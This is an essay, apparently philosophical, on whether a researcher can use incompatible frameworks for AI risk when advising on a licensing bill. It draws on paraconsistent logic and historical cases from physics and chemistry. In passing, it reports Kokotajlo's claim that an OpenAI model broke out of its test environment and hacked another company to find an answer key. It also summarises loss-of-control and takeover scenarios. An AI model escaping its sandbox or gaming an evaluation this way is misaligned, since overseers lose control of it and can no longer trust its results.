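# Can a researcher hold several incompatible frameworks and still act on AI risk under deep uncertainty?

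## What are the rival frameworks about AI risk, and why can nobody yet choose between them?

Researchers who study the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about what the technology is, how fast it will change the world and where the worst harm would come from. Some expect AI systems to take over AI research and then, within a few years, to surpass people at everything. Others expect AI to be a powerful invention that, like electricity, takes decades to spread through the economy. Still others worry less about speed than about institutions, which may stop serving people they no longer need. Each position is a framework, a connected set of concepts, assumptions and methods that a person can use to work out what the problem is, what counts as evidence and what would help.

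Frameworks are incompatible when they cannot all be true of the same matter, or when nobody can follow them all. A researcher faced with incompatible frameworks can settle on one or keep several in use, a policy called pluralism. One person can do this (individual pluralism), and so can a research community whose members hold different views (collective pluralism).

Pluralism gets difficult when somebody has to act. Suppose a legislature will vote this month on a bill that requires a licence to train the most capable AI models and bans publishing their weights, the learned numbers anyone can use to run a copy. A committee asks for advice from a researcher who finds both the case for rapid self-improvement and the case for slow diffusion credible. If AI is about to improve itself beyond human control, published weights could put such a system in everyone's hands, and the bill looks like a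 bare minimum. If AI will spread slowly, the bill hands a useful technology to a few large firms and leaves everyone else worse defended. She cannot advise both for and against the bill, and she has no way to find out before the vote which view is right.

### Rapid self-improvement

The best-known account of fast change is *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project, a small nonprofit, published in April 2025. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, co-wrote it. *AI 2027* follows an invented company, OpenBrain, that builds its models mainly to speed up AI research. Each model helps researchers build the next one sooner, and the next one helps more. In early 2026, OpenBrain makes algorithmic progress 50% faster than it would without its models. By January 2027 its newest model can triple the pace, and over that year the systems go from doing most of a research engineer's job to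 beating all humans at all tasks. The developers can write down how a model should behave and train it on the document, but they can't check whether the training worked.

The dates in *AI 2027* were a best guess. Its forecasters thought 2027 was the single most likely year for human-level general AI, but their medians were somewhat later, and they thought the final advance to superintelligence could plausibly go about five times slower or faster. They also said the scenario was not a recommendation. The AI Futures Project published its recommendation in July 2026 as *AI 2040*, a second scenario in which the American and Chinese governments hold superintelligence back from 2030 to 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that the group does not think people can prevent superintelligence, only delay it until the world is ready. In the 80,000 Hours interview *AI 2027's author returns with a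 plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo said the plan would prohibit rapid intelligence explosions driven by automated research. He thinks loss of control is more likely than not if the present race continues, and cites an incident in which an OpenAI model broke out of its test environment and hacked another company to look for an answer key.

### Slow diffusion

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, set out the opposing view in the same month in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so the term doesn't imply that AI is weak. They argue that a new AI method has large effects only after somebody turns it into a product, people adopt it, and firms and laws change around it, and that each step can only happen so fast. Factories had electric dynamos for nearly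 forty years before productivity rose much, because owners first had to redesign their buildings and their work. Narayanan and Kapoor see the same delay in recent figures. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but that use made up only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

If AI's effects arrive over decades, people will have many chances to steer them. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore favour resilience, the capacity to absorb a shock and recover, which they would build through early-warning systems, incident reporting, whistleblower protection and better defences. They reject nonproliferation, meaning policies that limit how many actors can obtain powerful AI. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in May 2026, they argue that models with published weights trail the best closed ones by months. Restrictions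 would therefore delay access by a few months at most, and they consider it more urgent to protect the hospitals, schools and power grids that attackers will reach anyway.

The *AI 2027* team answered the original essay in the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. They think the boldest adopters set the pace, and that the three that matter most are the AI companies, the government and the military. They cite a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without waiting for their hospitals. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because doctors can consult a chatbot without their hospital changing how it is organised. The AI companies are a much better example because they are skilled users, face little regulation, and can apply a new model to their own research immediately.

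But that case does not persuade Narayanan and Kapoor. In a later guide to their position, in the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, they reply that the bottlenecks lie outside the technology, so an AI system cannot remove them by improving its own design. They treat self-improvement, which is central to the other team's case, as close to a side issue.

### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could gradually lose their influence over economies, states and cultures. This could happen without a sudden leap in AI capability or a hostile machine, and even if every AI system did what its operator asked. On the paper's account, these systems serve people partly because people deliberately steer them by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, but more because they run on human labour and thought, and so have to look after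 the people who supply them. Once AI does the work better or more cheaply, that second reason no longer holds. A state that lives on taxes from AI profits has little incentive to represent its citizens, and a firm that insists on human oversight loses ground to competitors that don't. Fixing one problem can also worsen another: if the state makes up for lost wages, people come to depend on the state just as it stops depending on them.

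So making each AI system obey its designers is not enough. Kulveit and colleagues want governments and researchers to measure the loss of human influence, for instance by tracking AI's share of GDP and the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems make. They propose mandatory human oversight, taxes on AI revenue, and AI delegates that argue for people's interests. They acknowledge that limits on AI will mostly be stopgaps, because whoever drops them gains an advantage, and that nobody has "a concrete plausible plan" for stopping the process. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) challenges the premise that AI progress continues uninterrupted while human influence declines. That premise needs defending, because a society in serious decay might not keep paying for new data centres.

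Gradual disempowerment could happen in a world of slow diffusion or during a negotiated delay, so this framework is not simply a midpoint between the other two. It differs from both on what would help. The two frameworks that the researcher considering the bill finds credible may therefore overlook the same problem, since neither a licence nor a free market in models determines how much of running a country people hand over to AI.

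### Facts, concepts and values

Some of these conflicts are over facts, such as whether automated research will feed back on itself strongly and whether people are reorganising their work around AI. Evidence can in principle settle such questions, though the two 2025 teams disagree even on how fast AI is spreading now.

The frameworks also disagree about concepts. Narayanan and Kapoor regard superintelligence, as usually defined, as incoherent and would rather talk about power, the ability to change one's environment. The AI Futures Project replies that although nobody can say whether Mozart was smarter than Einstein, anybody can say he was smarter than a tree shrew, and that the second kind of gap is the one worth preparing for. The AI Futures Project also thinks safety requires AI systems with the right goals, while Narayanan and Kapoor think people can keep control of a system whatever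 its goals, through audits, access limits and oversight. Kulveit and colleagues apply the word "alignment" to whole societies as well as to machines. If an experiment showed that a model reliably followed its instructions, the AI Futures Project would consider it major progress, Narayanan and Kapoor would see one safeguard among many, and Kulveit would find the result largely irrelevant.

The frameworks also differ in values. Narayanan and Kapoor hold that a liberal state should not restrict freedom based on beliefs that reasonable people can reject, and they doubt that anyone can measure the harm of breaking that rule. Some people give extinction enormous weight because it would prevent every future life. Kulveit and colleagues count it as a huge loss if people live comfortably but no longer direct the economy, but someone who cares only about living standards would disagree.

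### One benchmark score, two readings

These kinds of conflict run together in practice, and a factual dispute can outlast the facts if the parties read them through different concepts. Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard (2025), in *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research*, trace many disputes in the field to two ideas of what intelligence is. Intelligence realists believe in one universal capacity that researchers can measure across all systems. Intelligence pluralists believe in many capacities, each bound to its context, that no single measure captures. (The label is unlucky. An intelligence pluralist has a view about minds and may be quite dogmatic about frameworks.)

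A formula that Oldenburg and colleagues take from Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter makes the difference exact. It defines the intelligence of an agent π as

Υ(π) = Σ w(μ) · V(π, μ),

where the sum runs over environments μ, V is how well the agent does in an environment, and w is the weight of that environment. Take an invented case. Model A scores 90 at coding and 40 at navigation, while model B scores 60 at both. With equal weights A wins, 65 to 60. If navigation counts three times as much as coding, B wins, 60 to 52.5. A realist thinks some weighting is meaningful, so that the total measures something real. A pluralist thinks the choice of weights is all there is to the ranking.

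When a new model beats its predecessor on a large battery of tests, the realist sees progress towards general intelligence and attributes the remaining failures to engineering problems that more data or a larger model may fix. The pluralist sees a system that its makers optimised for those tests, and takes the failures as signs of a basic mismatch between the system and the task. They differ in a similar way on risk, where realists tend to worry about superintelligence and look for one general solution, while pluralists tend to worry about separate dangers in separate domains. Oldenburg and colleagues inferred these positions from published work, not from a survey, and they describe a spectrum with many people in the middle. They also concede that pluralism may count any adaptation that works as intelligence, so that the word no longer distinguishes anything.

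A realist about intelligence could still expect AI to diffuse slowly. Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that benchmarks lack construct validity, meaning that they do not measure what people take them to measure. GPT-4 reportedly scored among the top 10% on the bar exam, but the exam rewards recall of law, and most of a lawyer's valuable work is drafting and judgement. *AI 2027*, by contrast, bases its forecast for 2025 and 2026 partly on extrapolated benchmark scores. A higher score therefore supports the framework in *AI 2027* but gives Narayanan and Kapoor no reason to revise theirs.

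### How deep the uncertainty goes

In a 2003 paper on models for policy, Warren Walker and colleagues ranked uncertainty by level. Under statistical uncertainty, people can state sound probabilities, as a car insurer can. Under scenario uncertainty, they can list what might happen but don't understand the mechanisms well enough to attach probabilities. Under recognised ignorance, they know that they don't know even the mechanisms, and they have only a weak basis for drawing up scenarios. Under total ignorance, they don't know what they don't know, which is close to what philosophers call unawareness.

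Different parts of AI risk involve different levels of uncertainty. Technical trends over a year or two are closest to the statistical end. Kokotajlo wrote a scenario in 2021 whose technical predictions Narayanan and Kapoor call "eerily accurate". They say its predictions about social effects mostly pointed the wrong way, and Kokotajlo conceded this. Social consequences therefore lie somewhere between scenario uncertainty and recognised ignorance. There are three detailed stories, and the disagreement is about the mechanism in each. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a grounded probability needs either a class of similar past events or a precise model, and that AI catastrophe has neither, which is why published estimates differ by orders of magnitude.

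This condition is called deep uncertainty, which means that people do not know, or cannot agree on, the right model of the system, the probabilities of the outcomes, or their value. In AI risk, all three are unknown or disputed.

### What studies of experts have found

Surveying more experts has so far measured their disagreement but not resolved it. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study, in which participants answer a survey in rounds and may revise their answers after seeing one another's anonymous answers and reasons. Of the 272 experts recruited from 37 countries, 214 completed all three rounds between September and November 2025. For each of 24 risks, experts with relevant knowledge divided 100 points among five levels of harm. The top level, catastrophe, covered outcomes such as more than a million deaths or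 more than $100 billion in losses within five years.

The experts' average estimate of the chance of catastrophe was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks if governments and companies carry on as now. The highest averages were 21.5% for dangerous capabilities and 21.0% for weapons and cyberattacks. With pragmatic countermeasures, five risks stayed above 10% and none fell below 5%. Yet when each expert named their three greatest concerns, only 26.8% included weapons and cyberattacks, the most common choice. Power centralisation followed with 23.5% and disinformation with 22.1%.

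These averages are weaker evidence about the three frameworks than they seem. A loss of $100 billion is far short of extinction, so someone who thinks AI is a normal technology could accept many of the figures. The panel consisted of risk specialists, some of them self-nominated, and Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that such people may be more worried than their peers. The experts' remaining disagreements are more informative. They differed most over the probability of catastrophic outcomes, especially for risks with no track record. Their disagreements about who is exposed to a risk were largely factual, but values were the main source of disagreement about who is responsible.

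Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, looked for the exact premises on which opponents disagree. They used several language models to break guests' statements about AI risk in 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast into chains of premises, and sorted the premises into current facts, forecasts, causal beliefs, definitions and values. On existential risk, they compared 9,182 pairs of optimistic and pessimistic arguments and judged that 82% of the pairs really contradicted each other. Then they looked for root disagreements, those that would remain if the speakers resolved all the others.

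| Type of premise | Share of root disagreements | Share expected from how often speakers use such premises |
|---|---|---|
| Causal belief | 40.1% | 28.6% |
| Forecast | 25.7% | 10.7% |
| Current fact | 19.0% | 38.6% |
| Value | 11.1% | 16.6% |

The computer scientists Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, for example, both regard extinction as unacceptable. They disagree about whether AI capabilities will advance gradually enough for safety work to keep up, and whether a society full of well-behaved AI systems could recover from a catastrophic failure.

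Definitions make up only the remaining 4% or so, which seems at odds with the importance Oldenburg and colleagues give to concepts. Both may be right, because speakers left about 40% of their definitional premises unstated. The language models tried to fill these in, but a disagreement about what intelligence is can easily be mistaken for one about what AI will do. The material also comes from a single podcast, and guests may reason differently in private. Still, the result is mildly encouraging, because evidence can change forecasts and causal beliefs, though not quickly. Koçak and colleagues note that an earlier project brought opposing experts together for months of structured argument and produced little convergence.

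### The objection

Critics of pluralism can accept all of this and still conclude that the researcher cannot act on both frameworks at once. They can argue that recommending an action means judging that it will turn out better than the alternatives, which requires a framework's account of what causes what and its standard of what is good. The researcher's two frameworks give opposite verdicts on the bill. If she advises a yes vote, she has relied on rapid self-improvement, and her professed respect for slow diffusion had no effect on her advice. The same problem arises, with the frameworks swapped, if she advises a no vote.

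She might look for a compromise, such as a licence with generous exemptions. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that mixing their account with *AI 2027* risks "an internally inconsistent hodgepodge", because each is a connected causal story and parts of one do not fit with parts of the other. A weak licence could be strict enough to entrench the large firms but too loose to contain anything dangerous. She might instead support only measures that both camps favour, such as transparency, and authors from the two camps have written a joint statement of common ground, but that would not answer the committee's question about this bill. Or she might give each framework a probability and calculate what to do. She would then need probabilities that, on one of the two views, nobody has grounds for, and a common scale for extinction and lost liberty that neither framework provides. By calculating this way,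 she would be adopting a further framework.

She can't avoid the choice by declining to answer, either. If enough advisers abstain, the bill fails and the weights stay legal to publish, which is the right outcome according to the slow-diffusion framework. According to this argument, every action presupposes one framework, so the pluralist either chooses one in secret or does nothing, and doing nothing has the same effect as acting on whichever framework supports the status quo.

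## Can contradictory theories be used together without incoherence?

The critics' complaint has an older counterpart in logic. In classical logic, the system that most university courses teach, a contradiction implies every sentence. Logicians call this explosion. Someone who believed two contradictory theories and reasoned freely from both could therefore justify any action.

Let A be "AI will take over AI research within a few years". Suppose the researcher considering the bill takes A from the rapid self-improvement framework and not-A from the slow diffusion framework. Let B be any sentence, such as "the legislature should ban calculators".

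1. She holds A, and she also holds not-A.
2. From A she infers "A or B", since an "or" sentence needs only one true half.
3. From "A or B" and not-A she infers B.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paraconsistent Logic* (1996), William of Soissons discovered this argument in the twelfth century, though it is now named after the modern logician C. I. Lewis.

In practice, nobody treats a contradiction as proof of every other claim. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paraconsistent Logic* gives the example of a leader who thinks war is always wrong and finds that her country has to fight one. She does not conclude that she may as well bomb civilians. Mathematicians have known since Bertrand Russell that naive set theory contains a contradiction, but none of them has offered Russell's paradox as a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers.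 People evidently have ways to keep a contradiction from justifying every conclusion, and an adviser might be able to use some of them.

### Ways to stop the explosion

The simplest way to use contradictory theories together is to apply each one in a separate domain. In 1913 Niels Bohr proposed that electrons circle the nucleus of an atom as planets circle the sun. According to the electrodynamics of the day, a circling electron must radiate energy and crash into the nucleus. Bohr postulated that an atom radiates only when it passes between certain "stationary" states. Bueno (2017), in *Scientific Pluralism, Consistency Preservation, and Inconsistency Toleration*, reads this as a restriction on where electrodynamics applies, so that no contradiction arises. He also points out that some questions fall in two theories' domains, such as what happens to quantum particles in a huge gravitational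 field, and that a boundary drawn only to avoid a contradiction doesn't help answer them.

Another way is to keep both theories but forbid any argument that combines premises from both. The Polish logician Stanisław Jaśkowski worked this out in 1948 by considering discussions in which one person asserts A and another asserts not-A. The group's record contains both claims, but nobody has asserted "A and not-A". Line 3 of the proof above takes a premise from each speaker, so Jaśkowski's rules block it.

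Nicholas Rescher and Ruth Manor gave a version in 1970 that is easy to apply to the bill. Sort the premises into the largest groups that are free of contradiction, and draw conclusions only within a group. Say the researcher starts with these premises:

- A.
- Not-A.
- If A, support the bill.
- If not-A, oppose the bill.
- Either way, make developers report accidents.

There are two such groups, one without A and one without not-A. On Rescher and Manor's rule, a conclusion counts if it follows from at least one group. The ban on calculators follows from neither, so the rule prevents explosion. But "support the bill" follows from one group and "oppose the bill" from the other, so both count. A stricter rule would keep only what follows from every group, which includes accident reporting but neither conclusion about the bill.

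A strict wall between theories is sometimes more than people need. Bryson Brown and Graham Priest devised a method called chunk and permeate to explain how the early calculus worked although its basic quantity was contradictory. To find the slope of x², Leibniz's contemporaries took an infinitely small number e and calculated

((x + e)² − x²) / e = (2xe + e²) / e = 2x + e.

To find the derivative of x², early users of calculus divided (x + e)² − x² by e, which requires that e is not zero, and got 2x + e. They then set e to zero and got 2x, which is correct. But using both assumptions without restriction also proves that 1 = 2. If e is zero, 1 × e equals 2 × e, and dividing both sides by e gives 1 = 2. Brown and Priest's reconstruction blocks this by splitting the reasoning into two chunks, one where e is not zero and one where it is. Only the formula 2x + e may pass from the first to the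 second.

One can also change the logic itself. In paraconsistent logics, a contradiction does not imply everything. One of the simplest, which Priest published in 1979, has three values: true, false, and both. Suppose A is both and B is only false. Then not-A is also both, and so is "A or B". Both premises of line 3 are at least partly true while its conclusion is only false, so the step is invalid. This is a serious loss, because line 3 is the ordinary method of elimination. A detective who knows that the butler or the cook did it, and that the butler didn't, can no longer conclude that the cook did it without first checking that the case contains no contradictions.

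There is little evidence that scientists give up classical logic when they work with inconsistent theories. Bueno quotes the philosopher Peter Vickers, who studied the standard examples of inconsistent science and found that the scientists involved kept using classical logic. Kevin Davey argued in 2014 that scientists never tolerate inconsistency and only isolate it. Martínez-Ordaz (2017), in *Holism, Inconsistency Toleration and Inconsistencies between Theory and Observation*, replies that they do tolerate it, and that philosophers have neglected cases where a theory conflicts with observations. The dispute matters little for an adviser, because isolating an inconsistency is enough to stop the explosion and lets her keep her everyday logic.

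### Partial truth

Newton da Costa and Steven French approach the problem through truth instead of inference. Their book *Science and Partial Truth*, reviewed in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, defines "quasi-truth" using two kinds of structure. A partial structure is a set of objects with relations that may hold for some objects, fail for others, and be left open for the rest. A total structure settles every open case without changing the settled ones. A sentence is quasi-true in the partial structure if it is true, in the ordinary sense, in at least one such total structure.

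In the case of AI, the partial structure is everything that people have established so far, which leaves open whether automated research will feed back on itself strongly. Completing the structure one way makes A true, and completing it the other way makes not-A true. Both are therefore quasi-true, but "A and not-A" is not, because no completion makes it true. This gives the ban on mixed arguments a basis beyond caution, since premises from different frameworks may belong to different completions of what we know. Bueno and da Costa (2007), in *Quasi-truth, paraconsistency, and the foundations of science*, conclude that a scientist who takes theories as quasi-true, and reasons with a paraconsistent logic, can rationally entertain inconsistent ones.

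Quasi-truth is a weak standard, though. Any story that fits the established facts meets it, even a silly one, and the definition gives no way to rank the stories that do.

### Why the evidence may not pick a winner

Scientists would not need these methods if they could quickly tell which of two theories is better. The historian and philosopher of science Thomas Kuhn argued in *Objectivity, Value Judgment, and Theory Choice* (1972) that they often can't, even when everyone involved is reasonable. He listed five qualities scientists want in a theory: accuracy, consistency (with itself and with other accepted theories), broad scope, simplicity, and fruitfulness in suggesting new findings. Scientists share these values, but each is imprecise, and they conflict with one another.

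Copernicus's sun-centred system was no more accurate than Ptolemy's until Kepler revised it more than sixty years after Copernicus died. Ptolemy's system was more consistent with the physics of the time, which needed a stationary earth to explain why stones fall. Which system was simpler depended on what one counted. Predicting a planet's position took about as much work in either, but Copernicus needed only one circle per planet to explain the rough pattern of its motion, while Ptolemy needed two. An astronomer in 1550 could choose either system without making a mistake.

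Agreeing on a precise ranking under each value might not be enough to choose a theory either. Suppose three theories X, Y and Z rank X-Y-Z on accuracy, Y-Z-X on simplicity and Z-X-Y on scope. Then X beats Y, Y beats Z and Z beats X, each on two values out of three, so counting values produces a circle. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that every rule for merging such rankings violates at least one of a few modest-looking conditions. Marcoci and Nguyen (2019), in *Objectivity, Ambiguity, and Theory Choice*, discuss Samir Okasha's use of that theorem against Kuhn. The theorem applies to bare rankings, so a scientist who can say how much more accurate X is may escape it, but people in the dispute about AI can seldom say that.

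In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), Kuhn argued that rival theories can be incommensurable, or lack a common measure. Their supporters use the same words in different senses, work on different problems and judge the answers by different standards. This doesn't mean that nobody can compare the theories. In chemistry, for example, Joseph Priestley heated a red compound of mercury in 1774 and collected a gas that was four to five times better than common air by his test of air quality. He called it "dephlogisticated air" because he thought it was air that had lost its phlogiston, the substance he believed burning bodies release. Antoine Lavoisier repeated the experiment and took the gas to be a component of ordinary air, which he later named oxygen. They even disagreed about what a well-run experiment of this kind should yield, as Kusch explains in *Scientific Pluralism and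 the Chemical Revolution* (2015). Priestley held that a careful chemist would always find some "fixed air" (carbon dioxide) as well, while Lavoisier blamed any fixed air on dirty equipment.

Incommensurability removes some of the apparent conflict between the pluralist's frameworks. If two camps mean different things by "intelligence", one can assert a sentence and the other deny it without contradicting each other. But these differences in meaning don't remove conflict over how to vote on a bill, because a yes vote is the same act whatever each camp means by its terms.

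### Accepting a theory and pursuing it

In *Progress and Its Problems* (1977), the philosopher Larry Laudan thought that Kuhn and his critics had failed to distinguish accepting a theory from pursuing it. Accepting a theory means treating it as if it were true, as an engineer treats mechanics when building a bridge, while pursuing it means spending time developing it. Laudan held that scientists should accept the theory that has solved the most important problems, but may pursue any theory that is solving problems at a good rate, even if it has solved few so far. Otherwise no new theory could be developed, because every new theory starts with fewer solved problems than established theories. He saw nothing irrational in a scientist who alternates between working on two inconsistent theories.

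Many of the choices AI researchers make are about pursuit. The researcher in the example could spend half the year measuring how much AI speeds up AI research and the other half studying how hospitals withstand cyberattacks, without contradicting herself. Legislators can't treat a ban this way, because it binds people even if its supporters consider it exploratory. Laudan's distinction makes room for pluralism in research, but it leaves open whether anyone can act on a framework without believing it.

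### Two models of the atomic nucleus

Nuclear physicists have used contradictory models of the nucleus side by side since the mid-twentieth century, an example that Margaret Morrison made well known among philosophers in a 2011 paper. In the liquid-drop model, the nucleus is a drop of incompressible fluid whose protons and neutrons constantly collide with their neighbours, like molecules in water. In the shell model, each proton or neutron moves almost freely through the nucleus in its own orbit, and the orbits are arranged in shells. The models contradict each other because a particle can't both constantly collide with its neighbours and move almost freely among them.

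The liquid-drop model explains fission, as a short calculation shows. Surface tension contributes about 17.8 × n^(2/3) MeV to the energy of a nucleus, where n is the number of protons and neutrons. Repulsion between the protons contributes about 0.71 × p² / n^(1/3) MeV, where p is the number of protons. If a uranium nucleus with n = 236 and p = 92 splits into equal halves, the total surface area grows by 26%, which adds about 177 MeV. The repulsion energy falls by 37%, or about 360 MeV. The split should therefore release roughly 180 MeV, and physicists measure about 200.

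The drop model doesn't work for other quantities. Nuclei are unusually stable if they have 2, 8, 20, 28, 50, 82 or 126 protons or neutrons, and nothing about a drop of fluid would make 50 more stable than 51. FAMU-FSU College of Engineering's *Shell model* also lists spin and magnetic moment as things a classical drop can't explain. In the shell model, the special numbers are those at which a shell is full. Oxygen-17 has eight protons and nine neutrons. The first eight of each fill their shells and contribute no net spin, so the model gives the nucleus the spin of the leftover neutron, 5/2, which matches the measured value.

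A physicist therefore chooses a model according to the quantity she wants. *Models of the Nucleus* uses the liquid-drop model for fission and scattering experiments, and the shell model for single-particle excitation and nuclear decay. The division isn't strict, since the liquid-drop model also helps with alpha decay. But physicists have long been comfortable with this. Inglis (1969), in *Nuclear models*, described each model as a simplification that can be useful in appropriate circumstances.

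Physicists have even combined the two. In the 1960s Vilen Strutinsky wanted the energy of heavy nuclei as they stretch towards fission, where both pictures matter. He took the bulk of the energy from the drop. From the shell model he took only the ripple, the difference between the energy it gives and a smoothed average of that energy:

E = E(drop) + [E(shell) − smoothed E(shell)].

The subtraction keeps Strutinsky from counting the bulk twice. His method is much like chunk and permeate, with an explicit rule about what may cross from one model to the other. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that mixing their account of AI with *AI 2027* produces a hodgepodge. Strutinsky's method shows that a mixture of incompatible theories can work very well, but he could test his against measured nuclei. A mixed account of AI can't be tested this way, because there is no comparable set of societies that have already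 been through advanced AI.

Philosophers disagree about what the inconsistency between nuclear models shows. Morrison took it as a sign that physicists lack a proper theoretical understanding of the nucleus. *Models of the Nucleus* tries to remove it by arguing that the models contradict each other about things, such as what the nucleus consists of, but agree about processes. Massimi (2018), in *Perspectival modeling*, thinks the problem is severe only for people who expect every good model to describe the essential properties of its object. In her view, some models are used to explore what might be possible. Physicists can correctly calculate the spin of oxygen-17 without accepting any of these three interpretations.

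### Electrochemistry before Arrhenius

Physicists mostly used the nuclear models to explain different facts, whereas nineteenth-century electrochemistry had several competing explanations for the same fact. In 1800 William Nicholson and Anthony Carlisle passed an electric current through water and got hydrogen at one wire and oxygen at the other. If the current was breaking up particles of water, the two gases should have come from the same spot, but they appeared inches apart.

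Johann Ritter thought that water was an element and that the current did not break it up. In his view, water became oxygen when it combined with positive electricity and hydrogen when it combined with negative. Chemists who believed that water was a compound explained the current's effect in several ways. Gaspard Monge supposed that each wire drew one ingredient out of the water around it and left a surplus of the other. Others supposed that electricity carried one half of a water particle invisibly across the vessel and released it at the far wire. Theodor Grotthuss imagined a chain of water molecules between the wires, in which each molecule passed one of its components to the next, so that only the ends of the chain gave off gas.

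None of these convinced everyone, and the question stayed open for most of the century. Electrochemists standardised their experiments anyway, without agreeing on how to explain the results. In the 1880s Svante Arrhenius proposed that a dissolved salt has partly split into charged particles, or ions, before any current flows. Each wire then acts on ions already in the liquid, so no molecule has to split at both wires at once.

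Hasok Chang, a historian and philosopher of science, tells this story in *Is Water H2O?* (2012) and argues that Arrhenius needed the rivals. The charged ions came from Jöns Jacob Berzelius. Michael Faraday had weakened the dominance of purely electrostatic explanations, and Rudolf Clausius had suggested that molecules in solution split spontaneously. Chang thinks that if chemists had settled on one system in 1820, Arrhenius could not have made his breakthrough in the way he did. Opposition remained useful afterwards. Henry Armstrong rejected Arrhenius's account of how salts dissolve, and de Berg (2013), in *Arrhenius and Armstrong*, credits both men with major contributions to the modern chemistry of such solutions.

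Chang concludes from cases like this that a science should cultivate several systems of practice at once, even incommensurable ones. Kusch describes two kinds of benefit that Chang claims for this policy. Benefits of toleration come from having more than one system. If one fails, scientists can turn to another, and different systems can suit different problems or aims, as classical and quantum mechanics do today. Benefits of interaction depend on contact between the systems. Scientists may merge them, as Arrhenius did, borrow from an opponent, as Lavoisier borrowed Priestley's results, or work harder because they have a rival.

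### How much the cases prove

Chang chose this example knowing its outcome, which chemists in 1820 did not know. A collection of productive rivalries can't show how often rivalry wastes time. Kusch makes this objection forcefully against Chang's other main example, the claim that chemists gave up phlogiston too soon and might have discovered the electron earlier if they had kept it. Martinus van Marum, the leading expert on the supposed link between phlogiston and electricity, decided in 1785 that Lavoisier's system suited his electrical research better. In France, 45 authors had accepted the core of Lavoisier's system by 1789 and another 24 declared their support in the 1790s, while six held out. Three of the chemists Chang lists as resisting after 1789 had died by 1786. Scerri similarly suspects that Chang, in his work on acids, selects the science that supports his philosophy.

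I find no good reply to this on behalf of phlogiston, but electrochemistry survives it.

Chemists abandoned phlogiston because they had strong evidence for its rival, whereas for most of the nineteenth century electrochemists had no such evidence for any of their competing theories. Together, these cases support a narrower policy than Chang's, which is to keep rival theories only while the evidence is poor. The evidence on AI risk is currently poor, as it was in electrochemistry, so this policy supports keeping rival frameworks for now.

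Critics also point out that physicists and chemists ultimately wanted a single theory, which fits both Morrison's diagnosis and Arrhenius's success. But wanting a single theory eventually is compatible with using several until then. Chang himself allows that a science may need a period of pluralism to reach a single, better system.

A more serious problem is that advising a legislature differs from working in a laboratory. A physicist who picks the wrong model gets a wrong number, notices, and tries the other model. Electrochemists could leave their central question open for eighty years because no experiment depended on the answer. The committee, however, wants its advice this month, and once a company has published a model's weights, nobody can recall the copies. The researcher also cannot apply each framework to a separate set of questions, as the nuclear physicist does, because the rapid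 self-improvement and slow diffusion frameworks both bear on the same vote.

Pluralists can fairly answer that much of the work on AI risk is more like laboratory research than voting on a bill. Researchers choose experiments, funders back several projects, and most of these choices can be revised next year. But that answer fails for the bill itself. The researcher can work out what follows from each framework without becoming incoherent, but she then has two valid arguments with opposite conclusions, and no logic, classical or paraconsistent, can determine which one she should send to the committee.

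## Does acting on a framework require believing it?

If the researcher advises the committee to pass the bill, a critic will say that she believed in rapid self-improvement all along. The critic relies on an old and respectable theory of belief.

Charles Sanders Peirce argued in *The Fixation of Belief* (1877) that a belief is a habit that will determine how someone acts when the occasion arises, while doubt only drives her to inquire until the doubt is gone. His example was the Assassins, who went to their deaths at their leader's command because they believed that obedience would earn them eternal happiness. On this theory, a researcher who believed both frameworks would have a habit of supporting such bills and a habit of opposing them. She can give the committee only one answer, so there seems to be at least one framework she never believed.

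Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge philosopher and mathematician, turned the idea into a measurement in *Truth and Probability*, which he wrote in 1926. His method works with bets, but he also gave the example of a traveller at a crossroads. She takes the road she thinks is right and then sees someone across the fields who would know. The less sure she is of her road, the further she will walk to ask. Say that reaching the right town is worth 100 more to her than reaching the wrong one, and that the longest detour she would make costs her 20 in time and trouble. Asking helps only if she is on the wrong road, so at the longest detour

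(1 − p) × 100 = 20,

and her degree of belief p that the road is right is 0.8. By watching enough choices like this, an observer could work out how strongly the researcher believes that AI will take over AI research within a few years, whatever she says about her pluralism.

Ramsey's method makes the objection more precise, but it doesn't support the critic's conclusion. The traveller keeps to her road with a degree of belief of 0.8 and would also keep to it at 0.6, so her choice doesn't show that she is convinced. An observer can work out her degree of belief only by knowing how much she values each outcome. Peirce also wrote that a belief guides action "according to its degree". In a later note, *Probability and Partial Belief* (1929), Ramsey stopped treating these numbers as psychology and took them as a consistency condition on the theory that people maximise expected utility, the value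 of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities.

So supporting the bill doesn't prove that the researcher believes in rapid self-improvement. The critic can still object that her memo to the committee assumes rapid self-improvement, and ask what entitles her to use a premise she only half believes.

### Using a premise without believing it

Several philosophers argue that people can accept a claim without believing it. The best-known version comes from Bas van Fraassen's *The Scientific Image* (1980). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructive Empiricism*, van Fraassen thinks that accepting a theory involves believing only that it is right about everything observable, and committing to keep working within it. On this view, a physicist can explain experiments in terms of electrons without having an opinion on whether electrons exist.

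Van Fraassen's version of acceptance is not much use to the researcher, because it requires her to believe a framework's claims about observable events. The frameworks about AI disagree about such events, including whether AI will take over AI research. To accept both *AI 2027* and slow diffusion, she would have to believe contradictory forecasts.

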